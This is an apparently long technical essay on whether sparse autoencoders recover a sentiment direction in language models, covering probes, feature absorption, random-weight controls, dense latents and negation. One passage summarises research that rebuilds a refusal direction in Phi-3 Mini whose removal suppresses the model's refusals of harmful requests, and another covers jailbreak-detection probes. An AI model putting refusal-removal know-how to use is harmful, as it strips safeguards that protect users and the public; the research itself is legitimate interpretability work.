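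A high score can also come from something unrelated to the task. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that identified each of three categories of news with an AUC of about 0.99, yet its automatic description mentioned mathematical and programming notation. They attribute its success to the length of the texts. If angry reviews tend to be longer than happy ones, a search for a sentiment latent could find one that tracks length instead, so the positive and negative texts should have similar lengths.

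Probes worked better on SAEs with more active latents, while dictionary size hardly mattered. This fits Rajamanoharan's diagnosis that sparse codes discard information a classifier could have used. But more active latents don't necessarily make each latent a better match for one of the model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a synthetic experiment with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50. The best setting for classifying reviews may therefore be a poor one for finding a sentiment direction.

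### Why the authors withdrew an earlier positive result

Better comparisons removed most of the advantages that Kantamneni and Engels first saw in SAE probes. They had been fairly optimistic after a two-week project on more than 60 datasets, in which SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% with fewer than 34 training examples. They also thought that the probes were robust to wrong labels and useful for finding faults in datasets.

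One latent could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a period. The researchers could also detect this fault without an interpretable latent, although one had seemed necessary at first. When they ran their ordinary logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation.

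The other case was CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences often differed from the labels, and the latent was frequently right. A quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. Logistic regression also pointed to the labelling problem, but the latent classified the mislabelled sentences much better than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels. Sentiment labels contain errors too, especially for lukewarm reviews, so a good sentiment latent could have a similar advantage.

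Another correction concerned probes that combine several tokens. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability research site, that classifiers based on latents could compete with classifiers based on raw activations at detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons. The latent classifiers used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the raw-activation classifiers used each coordinate's highest value in the same way. This is a weak baseline because a single coordinate's highest value means little.

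Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline, a probe that learns two vectors, q and v:

score = a₁(h₁·v) + a₂(h₂·v) + a₃(h₃·v) + …

Here h₁, h₂, … are the activations at successive tokens. The weights a₁, a₂, … add up to 1, and a token gets more weight the larger its activation's component along q. The probe projects every token's activation onto the same direction v and learns how much weight to give each one. On a sample of 60 tasks, taking the highest value of each latent across tokens raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. Adding the new baseline reduced that share to 8.7%.

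The results for tweets labelled as happy or sad are the closest to sentiment among these comparisons:

| Classifier | AUC, happy tweets | AUC, sad tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, last token | 0.787 | 0.710 |
| Best SAE probe | 0.853 | 0.746 |
| Raw activations, learned token weights | 0.851 | 0.777 |

The best SAE probe looks clearly better than the first row. It matches the third row on happy tweets but does worse on sad ones. The third row also supports the linear view of sentiment, because that probe tests for emotion along a single direction at every token.

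This weakens the positive results of Gallifant and colleagues, who gave the whole text only to their SAE classifier. They also reduced the latents to ones and zeros, which made performance worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it. The two studies still differ in their data and in how they chose latents, so the choice of tokens can't explain the whole disagreement, as Lamsiyah and colleagues caution.

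### Google DeepMind's results and the question of labels

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested SAEs on a single task in more depth. They trained probes on a chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They then tested the probes on prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. The team expected a probe on a few SAE latents to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, which can pick up any accidental difference between the two classes.

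Instead, the ordinary probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts, and the best single latent did worse. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on prompts like those in the training data but lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did slightly worse than probes on the original activations, so the dictionary had lost some relevant information. The team moved away from SAE research for the time being because of these results and negative results from other groups.

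Smith and colleagues acknowledge that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model. A linear probe could detect it by combining many other features, in which case the SAE should have no latent for it. This defence is less convincing for sentiment, because Tigges and colleagues changed Pythia's sentiment outputs by patching a single direction. If a dictionary for the same layer has no matching latents, it more likely missed something the model uses.

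Defenders of SAEs object that comparing them with linear probes is unfair, because a probe is trained on labels for the exact concept being tested, while an SAE has to find concepts without labels. One reader of DeepMind's results imagined a latent for a concept that correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. The latent would lose to a probe even if its concept were the one the model used. Similarly, a model might track whether a reviewer would recommend a film, which is close to the star rating but not identical.

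Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable latents might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers benefit from relying on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find those concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

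The argument about labels is strongest when nobody knows what to look for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes SAEs as a tool for analysing large collections of text, for example to find biases in training data. Its co-authors include Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who also co-wrote DeepMind's negative results, so they evidently still see a use for SAEs in exploration. Sentiment is different because labelled reviews are plentiful, and anyone who only wants to classify them can train a probe. Training without labels explains why an SAE might do worse than a probe, but it isn't evidence that the dictionary contains a sentiment feature.

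### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary that preserves polarity may still have no single latent that represents it. Lamsiyah and colleagues summarise two ways this can happen, both described by Chanin and colleagues (2024). In feature splitting, the dictionary spreads one concept across several latents. In feature absorption, a specialised latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs.

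When a dictionary splits sentiment across many latents, a researcher who checks only single latents may conclude that the SAE has hardly any information about sentiment. Suppose a dictionary has 20 latents for different kinds of praise, each of which fires on a different 5% of positive reviews and never on a negative one. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a probe on one latent classifies every negative review correctly but only 5% of the positive ones, so its accuracy is 52.5%. A probe on ten latents reaches 75%, and a probe on all 20 reaches 100%.

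With absorption, a general latent for positive sentiment exists but has gaps. Here is a made-up example with two-dimensional activations, where the first coordinate is polarity and the second is whether the word concerns food:

| Word | Activation | "Positive" latent | "Food" latent | "Food praise" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| noodles | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| delicious | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

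The decoder vectors of the three latents are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), so the dictionary reconstructs each word correctly. It could also represent "delicious" without the third latent, by setting the first two to 1. But as with combined latents for topic and polarity, the L1 penalty is lower when one latent replaces two, so training favours the version in which the positive latent is inactive on "delicious". The encoder can produce this by computing the positive latent as ReLU(polarity − food), which is 1 for "superb" and 0 for "delicious".

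The gap is hard to notice. Only positive words activate the positive latent, so its top examples would look like clean evidence of a sentiment feature, and its decoder vector is exactly the polarity direction. But it would miss much of the praise in restaurant reviews, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model represents sentiment about food differently from sentiment about films. Removing the latent would also leave "delicious" positive, because the food-praise latent contains polarity too. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive latent as a sign that the information is missing.

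In this example, no sentiment information is lost, because a linear probe that adds the positive and food-praise latents together classifies all three words correctly. Absorption therefore hurts probes on a few latents much more than probes on the whole dictionary, and a large difference in accuracy between the two would be a reason to check for absorption.

Changes to SAE training may reduce the problem. Matryoshka SAEs contain a small dictionary inside a larger one. The small one is trained to reconstruct the activations by itself, which encourages it to keep general latents. Smith and colleagues thought this approach had made substantial progress on absorption, but it hasn't clearly produced better classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the newest of which was the Matryoshka SAE. The newer designs did slightly better overall, but the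 difference was not statistically significant.

### Dictionaries for untrained models

Even a latent with a convincing description may have little to do with what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. They randomised all the weights in some copies, and all except the embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for its tokens) in others. They also tested Pythia as it was before its first training step.

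A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents from each SAE. It then used the description to predict whether marked tokens in a text activate the latent. In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for these predictions overlapped between the trained and random models. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. In Pythia-70M, the random copies scored noticeably lower than the trained model, so the problem is less severe in the smallest models.

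A random network can produce interpretable latents because language is already sparse and regular. The word "superb" appears in few texts, and it enters the network as the same vector every time. If random layers preserve enough of that vector, an SAE can learn a latent that is accurately described as "superb", even though the network has learned nothing about praise. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models usually fired on one or a few distinct tokens, in later layers as well as early ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

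Anyone who claims to have found a sentiment latent should therefore repeat the search on a copy of the model with randomized weights. They should train an SAE with the same settings, pick the best latent using the same labelled reviews, and compare the two latents' scores on held-out reviews. This comparison also corrects for luck, since the best of 16,000 latents will probably fit a small set of reviews fairly well by chance.

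For sentiment, it matters whether the random copy keeps the trained embeddings. These may already place "superb" close to "excellent", so a copy that keeps them could yield a latent for praise in general. If that latent classifies reviews as well as the trained model's latent does, the test detects no contribution from the layers above the embeddings. If the embeddings are random too, the two words have unrelated vectors, and the copy is likely to yield only latents for separate words.

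Looking for the latent at commas and periods would make the test harder, but it would still need a comparison with a copy of the model that has random weights. Attention with random weights still mixes earlier tokens into the vector at a comma, so a latent there could pick up traces of "superb" without any learned summary of the sentence. Changing the latent's value and measuring the logit difference avoids this problem, because a random model's output has no sensible relation to sentiment.

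## What would count as recovering the direction

Two researchers can agree on every measurement of a dictionary and still disagree about whether it recovered sentiment, because they apply different tests. The same dictionary could do well when a probe uses all its latents and poorly when only a few are used. Yin and colleagues' probe on all the latents of a Pythia SAE distinguished positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, which suggests that the latents preserved polarity. Smith and colleagues were disappointed when a few latents did worse than an ordinary probe at detecting harmful requests.

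The tests in use fall into four groups:

- Alignment: one latent has a decoder vector that points almost exactly along s.
- Combination: a few latents, suitably weighted, give the sentiment activation.
- Readout: a linear probe can still read polarity from the SAE's reconstruction.
- Intervention: changing the relevant latents moves the model's output as much as patching along s does.

A dictionary can pass some of these tests and fail others. If an SAE spreads polarity across 500 latents, it passes on readout but fails on combination. An SAE can also pass on readout but fail on intervention, because a new probe adapts to the reconstruction's distortions, while the model's later layers have fixed weights and can't adapt.

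Alignment depends the most on luck in training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Whether a single SAE has an aligned latent could therefore be an accident of its training run.

### Separate latents for praise and complaint

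Alignment has a further problem with sentiment, since polarity has two ends and a latent's activation can't be negative. Let c be a direction for emotional charge and s the sentiment direction, both of length one and at right angles to each other. Suppose positive words lie at c + s, negative words at c − s and neutral words at zero. A dictionary could then have one latent for praise and one for complaint, with these decoder vectors:

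p = (c + s)/√2 and n = (c − s)/√2

For "superb", p has an activation of 1.41 and n is inactive. For "dreadful", n has an activation of 1.41 and p is inactive. Separate latents for c, s and −s could also reconstruct both words, but the L1 penalty favours p and n, just as it favours combined latents for topic and polarity.

This dictionary reconstructs every word perfectly, but its decoder vectors p and n have cosines of only 0.71 and −0.71 with s, so a search for a latent with a cosine above 0.9 would find nothing. The DAS and k-means directions in GPT-2 small have a cosine of 0.73, and Tigges and colleagues count them as two estimates of the same direction. The difference p − n is 1.41s, which lies exactly along s.

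Now suppose a researcher asks the dictionary to rebuild s itself. The exact answer is 0.71p − 0.71n, which an SAE can't produce because it would need a negative activation. The best it can do is to use p alone:

0.71p = 0.5c + 0.5s

s − 0.71p = 0.5s − 0.5c

The remainder has a squared length of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so half of s is unexplained, and the reconstruction contains emotional charge that s doesn't have. The researcher might conclude that the dictionary had half missed sentiment, although it makes no error on any word. This happens because s is a difference between activations, and no word in the example has s as its activation.

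| Test | Result for this dictionary |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Best cosine is 0.71 |
| Combination | Two latents give s exactly |
| Readout | No loss |
| Intervention | Full effect from swapping both latents |

To turn "dreadful" into "superb", the intervention has to switch n off and p on. Switching off n alone moves the word from c − s to zero, which makes it neutral. Switching on p alone moves it to 2c, which is highly charged but has no polarity.

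The vectors c and s span the same plane as p and n, which is why Tigges and colleagues see no well-defined difference between one two-ended direction and two separate ones. The two descriptions differ only in their L1 penalty. Someone who requires a latent along s is therefore rejecting a dictionary for using different axes, even though those axes span the right plane.

The example also shows that latents for opposites such as "happy" and "sad" need not have opposite decoder vectors. The cosine between p and n is 0, not −1, because the charge they share cancels their opposite polarity. In Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, pairs of opposites have cosines close to those of random pairs. That fits the example, but it would also fit a dictionary that failed to capture the connection between the two words, since unrelated latents tend to be nearly perpendicular too. Comparing the difference between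 the two decoder vectors with s would be more informative.

### Decomposing a difference vector

The mean-difference and k-means directions for sentiment are both differences between average activations. A researcher might look for one in a dictionary by passing it through the SAE's encoder and seeing which latents become active. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show why this gives misleading answers. They used 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. One prompt in each pair ended with the corrigible answer and the other with the alternative. They averaged the differences between the paired prompts' activations in a chat version of Gemma 2 2B to get a steering vector, which can be added to the model's activations to change its behaviour.

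Encoding the steering vector gave almost the same result as encoding a vector of zeros. The most active latent had a value of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, and four of the top five latents were the same. The encoder adds an offset to each latent before the ReLU, and a steering vector is so much shorter than a normal activation that the offsets mostly determine the result.

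Lengthening the vector doesn't fix this. Normal activations have a large negative component along that top latent's direction, whatever the text, and the SAE learned an offset of 86.20 to compensate. Subtracting one activation from another removes this shared component, so the offset is no longer cancelled out and activates the latent.

Mayne and colleagues also found a problem caused by SAEs not allowing negative activations. Of the latents that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. These latents should have negative coefficients in the steering vector, but the SAE can only give them zero. One of them had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with another latent that rarely fired on either kind of prompt. Subtracting the first is similar to adding the second, so the SAE activated the second. In the same way, a sentiment direction could seem to contain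 a latent that hardly ever fires on reviews.

They suggest encoding the two texts separately, then subtracting one code from the other. With the latents for praise and complaint, "superb" has the code (1.41, 0) and "dreadful" has (0, 1.41). The difference is (1.41, −1.41), which decodes to 1.41p − 1.41n = 2s, exactly the difference between the two words. They leave testing this to later work and warn that the difference includes the errors of both encodings.

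The post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports a small test of this idea on the refusal of harmful requests in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. The researchers tried to rebuild a direction whose removal makes the model stop refusing. They mainly used gradient pursuit, which keeps the decoder vectors but replaces the encoder with a search for the few latents that best rebuild a given vector. This method rebuilt the refusal direction from two latents. Judging by the texts that activate them most, the researchers considered both to be related to refusal, though one seems to fire more on apologies. Removing the rebuilt direction suppressed refusals better than removing the original, with no loss on a test of general knowledge. The same two latents ranked highest when the researchers subtracted the average code for harmless texts from the average code for harmful ones.

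This succeeds on both combination and intervention, but the success is fragile. The researchers tested it on only 100 prompts with a single model as judge, and the results got worse when they used more or fewer latents. They had less success with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Three latents reproduced it only weakly in Phi-3, and the researchers found no sparse combination that worked in two generations of Gemma.

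The SAE's training text also matters. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on web text for the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B gave no sparse, interpretable reconstruction of the refusal direction, and proposes training on chat data instead. Web text contains few refusals by chatbots but plenty of praise and complaint, so this failure seems less likely for sentiment.

### High explained variance can hide a lost direction

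Researchers often report the share of activation variance that an SAE explains, but a high share doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction preserves polarity. Suppose sentiment accounts for 4% of the variance, and a dictionary reconstructs everything else perfectly but gives every text the same value along s. The dictionary would explain 96% of the variance, yet a probe on its reconstruction would classify polarity no better than chance.

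Sentiment would still be prominent if it accounted for 4% of the variance. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so the average direction accounts for about 0.2%, a twentieth as much. In the smaller Qwen2.5 model, Khan and colleagues' whole emotion space held less than 5% of the squared size of the activations.

In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) uses a two-dimensional example to prove that even two dictionaries with the same error and the same number of active latents can differ in what they preserve. One SAE reconstructs the activation (1, 0) as (1.5, 0) and reconstructs (0, 1) exactly. The other reconstructs (1, 0) exactly and (0, 1) as (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per input. But only the first SAE distorts a probe that has to pick out (1, 0), and only the second distorts a probe for (0, 1).

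Deshpande measures this by fitting the best linear probe twice, once to the original activations and once to the reconstructions, and comparing the predictions. The probes use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. If a direction has total squared size v across the examples, and the strength of the penalty is 1, then leaving that direction out has these costs:

cost in squared error = v

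cost in probe predictions = (v/(v + 1))²

Suppose v = 100 for a strong direction and v = 4 for sentiment. Dropping the strong direction adds 100 to the squared error, and dropping sentiment adds 4. The corresponding increases in probe-prediction error are 0.98 and 0.64. The strong direction therefore counts 25 times as much as sentiment in ordinary training, but only about one and a half times as much in training on probe predictions. If there were room for just one direction, both methods would still drop sentiment. To reverse the order, one would have to give probes for sentiment at least 1.53 times the weight of the others. This calculation leaves out sparsity. In simulations with sparse features, Deshpande found that giving extra weight to a chosen set of weak features reduced the distortion of probes for them by 25.3%, with no measurable loss in reconstruction.

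Deshpande trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with the probe term added to the usual loss, using random targets instead of labelled concepts. The SAEs had 16,384 latents, about 32 of them active per token, and read the residual stream after the eighth layer. Across three pairs of training runs, the new term reduced probe distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing reconstruction error. About two thirds of random probes clearly benefited, but 9% to 10% clearly did better with the ordinary SAE. The term could therefore increase distortion for a sentiment probe even while reducing it on average.

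The improved SAEs also did worse on some tests. When Deshpande put their reconstructions back into GPT-2, the model's predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original than with the ordinary SAE, but its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 points lower on sentences where it has to supply the right name. In one pair of SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M, probes on five latents from the improved SAE scored 0.004 lower in AUC across 113 classification tasks. This is only one pair, but it is direct evidence that better readout need not put a concept into fewer latents.

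### Is sentiment sparse?

SAE training favors features that are absent from most inputs, and sentiment may not be one of them. Sentiment looks sparse at the level of words because most words are neutral, so they fill the wide middle of the axis that Tigges and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. But a model that tracks a review's tone may represent some polarity at every token after the first opinion, as it does at commas, and in a collection of reviews that would be most tokens.

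Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. These latents are hard to interpret, and researchers had suspected that they were side effects of training. They tested this in Gemma 2 2B by removing the space spanned by the dense latents from the activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again, so the cause lies in the residual stream.

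Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions. For pairs of latents, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine between the encoder vectors by the cosine between the decoder vectors. Most latents active on over 30% of tokens had a partner for which this product was above 0.9, and the same pattern appeared in GPT-2. An SAE can evidently use two latents for the two ends of one line, which for sentiment would be s and −s. A dictionary could thus pass a test of alignment if it represents a running tone that is present at most tokens, and fail if it represents only the occasional emotionally charged word, for which p and n give a sparser code.

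Nobody seems to have found such a pair for sentiment. Sun and colleagues sort dense latents into six classes: position in the text, the current topic, uncertainty about the next token, the first letter of the next token, parts of speech, and the directions of greatest variance. None of these classes is for sentiment, but Sun and colleagues weren't looking for it and didn't classify every dense latent.

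A sentiment pair might also be easy to confuse with a pair that tracks the topic. The two ends of such a pair corresponded to facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and to healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along several of these pairs and used a second language model to judge which end the output resembled. Its answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples it was given came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. For a sentiment pair, the two rates should be about equal, because the pair's ends should mean the same thing in every text.

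### Labelled dictionaries as a yardstick

Even with the right test, a score is hard to judge without knowing what a good dictionary could achieve. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) build a dictionary from labels as a reference point. They return to the task in which GPT-2 small must supply the name that appears only once in a sentence. Three attributes describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which comes first. The vector for each attribute value is the average activation over sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. Adding a sentence's three vectors to the overall average reconstructs its activation. To change a name, they subtract the old name's vector and add the new one's.

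These simple edits led to the same prediction as swapping in the real activations more than 80% of the time, except for edits to the repeated name, which often made too little difference to measure.

The researchers then tried to make the same changes with SAEs trained on the attention heads involved. For each sentence, a search chose up to k latents to switch off or on, to bring the activation as close as possible to that of the altered sentence. The search can choose different latents for each sentence, without anyone interpreting them. This test would suit sentiment. A dictionary with 20 latents for different kinds of praise does badly in a probe on one latent, but two changes per review could still turn a complaint into praise.

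SAEs trained on sentences from the task could make some of the edits with two to six latents, though less well than the labelled dictionary. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more latents, and the edits replaced nearly everything in the reconstruction. These SAEs did about as well as task-trained SAEs with random, fixed decoder vectors. That is a poor result for the kind of SAE that interests people most, but Makelov and colleagues tested one task in one model and didn't tune their SAEs extensively.

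They also found a way an SAE can miss something the model uses. In one attention head, both names affected the answer about equally, but the vectors for the repeated name were slightly shorter. The SAEs learned many latents for the other name and few for the repeated one. When the researchers shortened the longer vectors, more latents for the repeated name appeared. An SAE could miss polarity in the same way if the part of an activation that identifies the word "superb" is larger than the part for its polarity. By contrast, the SAEs split the binary attribute, which name comes first, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning.

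The method can be applied to sentiment by treating polarity as one attribute and, say, film genre as another. With equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the vector for "positive" is half the difference between the two groups' means, and the vector for "negative" is its opposite. In the example with emotional charge, the average of c + s and c − s is c, so the charge becomes part of the overall average and the two vectors are s and −s. A labelled dictionary thus finds the sentiment direction where an SAE finds p and n. The labelled dictionary provides a direction for comparison and an effect on the output to match.

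Averages are misleading when attributes are correlated. Imagine 50 horror films with 10 positive reviews and 40 negative ones, and 50 comedies with the reverse. Let g be the direction for genre, so that an activation is s or −s for polarity plus g for horror or −g for comedy. The average over positive reviews is then

s + (10 − 40)/50 × g = s − 0.6g

which is partly a direction for comedy. For such cases, Makelov and colleagues recommend least squares, which fits the vectors for all attributes at once and would recover s and g separately here. *SAGE* (2024), which adapts the approach to larger SAEs, also uses this version.

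One could then score an SAE on a scale where a random dictionary gets 0% and the labelled one gets 100%. Suppose swapping polarity changes the logit difference by 80% with the labelled dictionary, by 50% with two SAE latents, and by 10% with two latents from a dictionary with random decoder vectors. The SAE then scores (50 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 57%. The scale only makes sense where the labelled dictionary works. If that dictionary barely changes the output at some layer or token, the attributes may be wrong there, and a low score for the SAE would be uninformative.

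## What negation shows about linearity

A labelled dictionary rebuilds an activation by adding one vector for each attribute of the text. For a phrase like "not good", the natural attributes are the polarity of the word and whether it is negated. No sum of those two gives the polarity of the phrase, because "not" makes "good" worse and "bad" better. This limits how a model can compute the phrase's polarity, but it doesn't determine how the model stores the result.

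### The four cases

Let w be the polarity of the word, +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". Let n be −1 if a negation applies to the word and +1 if none does. If negation simply reverses polarity, the polarity of the phrase is the product wn. Now take any score that adds the two attributes, with weights a and b and a constant d:

score = aw + bn + d

| Phrase | w | n | wn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
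| good | +1 | +1 | +1 | a + b + d |
| not good | +1 | −1 | −1 | a − b + d |
| bad | −1 | +1 | −1 | −a + b + d |
| not bad | −1 | −1 | +1 | −a − b + d |

The scores for "good" and "not bad" add up to 2d, because everything else cancels. Both scores should be positive, so d must be positive. The scores for "not good" and "bad" also add up to 2d, but both should be negative, so d must be negative. No choice of a, b and d can satisfy both conditions.

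A sum can still get three of the four right. With a = 1, b = 1 and d = −1, only "not bad" comes out wrong. Most words in ordinary text are not negated, so a sum can score very well on it. If 100 phrases included 45 like "good", 45 like "bad", 5 like "not good" and 5 like "not bad", the sum would classify 95 correctly. High accuracy on reviews is therefore poor evidence that a probe, or a model, handles negation.

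The proof covers a linear readout from a vector that contains only w and n. If a layer has already computed wn and added it to the residual stream along s, a dot product with s is enough to read it. The linear representation hypothesis allows this because it does not restrict how a model computes a feature's strength, so a linear representation can depend on a nonlinear computation.

A sentiment direction could represent the polarity of words or the polarity of phrases. The toy film reviews of Tigges and colleagues contain no negations, so n is always +1 and the phrase's polarity, wn, equals the word's polarity, w. A direction derived from "incredible" and "horrible" in these reviews might therefore represent either, and only text with negations can distinguish them.

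### How a transformer can compute the product

The first step is to get w and n into the same vector. An attention head at "good" can attend to "not" and copy a signal from it along some direction t. The vector at "good" then contains w along s and n along t. This step only adds a signal, so it can't reverse the sentiment yet.

The MLP can do the rest, because its neurons are nonlinear. Two neurons are enough:

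A = ReLU(w − n − 1)

B = ReLU(−w − n − 1)

Neuron A is 1 for "not good" and 0 for the other three phrases, and neuron B is 1 for "not bad" and 0 for the others. Suppose the MLP adds −2A + 2B along s. Then "not" changes the sentiment activation of "good" from 1 to −1 and that of "bad" from −1 to 1. Without "not", both neurons are 0 and the activation stays the same. The activation along s is now wn instead of w. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth version of ReLU, but the same scheme works approximately.

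Attention can also multiply, since a head's output is a weight times a value, and the weight depends on the vectors at both the attending token and the attended one. Suppose the vector at "good" holds both w and n. One head at the period attends to words without a negation and copies w, and another attends to negated words and writes −w. The period receives wn, although the sentiment activation at "good" does not change.

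Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a similar sequence in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts were factual, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Early attention layers moved information about "not" to the negated word, where a linear classifier could detect it almost perfectly by layer 4. The word's vector then looked like a sum of "not" and the word. In the middle layers, attention carried new information to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", for instance, its output raised the score of "solid". A judge model identified such tokens for more than 80% of prompts, and suppression of the original concept for more than 30%. The criterion was lenient, because one related token among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough.

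Zhou and colleagues also show why a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model failed to compute the negation. Adding "not" shifted the scores towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of prompt pairs across six models. Yet the models preferred the right answer on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, and their wrong completions included "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Later attention heads were promoting words related to the topic, whether or not they fit the negation. When the researchers stopped later attention layers from attending to most of the prompt, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%. A small model could likewise represent "not good" correctly in its middle layers and still classify a review as positive.

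### When "not terrible" does not mean "good"

The product wn treats negation as a full reversal, which is too simple for English. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, describes two early rules for programs that scored text word by word. Kennedy and Inkpen flipped the polarity of negated words, while Taboada and colleagues changed the strength of a negated word's sentiment by a fixed amount. With made-up scores and a shift of 4 towards the opposite polarity, the two rules give these results:

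| Word | Score | Negated, by flipping | Negated, by shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | +5 | −5 | +1 |
| good | +3 | −3 | −1 |
| bad | −3 | +3 | +1 |
| terrible | −5 | +5 | −1 |

Flipping the sentiment of "terrible" makes "not terrible" as strong a compliment as "excellent", while shifting it leaves the phrase mildly negative, which is closer to how people use it. The effect may also differ between positive and negative words. *Linguistically Regularized LSTMs for Sentiment Classification* (2016) states that "not good" is negative but "not bad" is neutral. It therefore gives each negation word its own learned matrix, which transforms the neighbouring text's sentiment class probabilities. Readers' ratings, such as SST's phrase labels, would be better evidence than a statement about usage.

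The four-case proof still holds if "not bad" is neutral. The scores for "good" and "not bad" must have a positive sum, and the scores for "bad" and "not good" a negative one. A score that adds one term for the adjective and another for negation can't meet both conditions, because it makes the two sums equal.

But the signs alone no longer rule out a sum if readers judge "not terrible" to be negative. Then only "good" is positive, and the score w + n − 1 gets every sign right. However, it gives "terrible" −1 and "not terrible" −3, so it scores the milder phrase as more negative. Comparing each phrase with its unnegated word does rule out a sum. "Not good" should score below "good", and "not terrible" should score above "terrible", but negation changes a sum by the same amount for every word.

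Finding n can be difficult too. According to *Sentiment Analysis*, programs often treated a negation as applying to everything up to the next punctuation mark. In "not only good but moving", that rule would wrongly reverse "good". A model therefore has to determine whether "not" reverses the word, rather than just detect "not" nearby.

### Four possible findings

Suppose a researcher has a direction s from plain adjectives and measures it on negated phrases. Four outcomes are possible:

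- The sentiment activation changes sign at the negated word itself.
- It stays the same at the word, and only a later token such as the period carries the reversed value.
- A linear readout works on negated phrases, but it needs a different direction.
- No linear readout gives the polarity of the phrase.

If "good" itself becomes negative after "not", s represents more than the word's usual polarity. This outcome would best support the one-direction view, because the result lies on the original axis even though the computation is nonlinear. In a dictionary, the latent for praise should turn off at "good" and the latent for complaint should turn on. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes SAEs whose activations can be negative, because the usual nonnegative activations split an axis like sentiment into two latents or lose one of its ends. In such an SAE, one latent could represent the reversal by changing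 sign.

If s is reversed only at the period, it can still represent phrase polarity linearly, but only at some tokens. At the word, it would represent the word's own polarity. This would fit the finding that sentiment collects at punctuation. A praise latent's highest value in a text would then be misleading, because the latent would fire on "good" in "not good" even if the dictionary represented the phrase correctly at the period.

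When the negation comes after a sentiment word, the model can't reverse the sentiment at that word. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "good" has exactly the same vector in "Was it good? Hardly." as in "Was it good? Absolutely." An SAE latent at "good" must also have the same activation in both, since the SAE's only input is that vector. The model can represent the reversal only at "Hardly" or later, so an experiment that measures activations only at the sentiment words will always miss this kind of negation.

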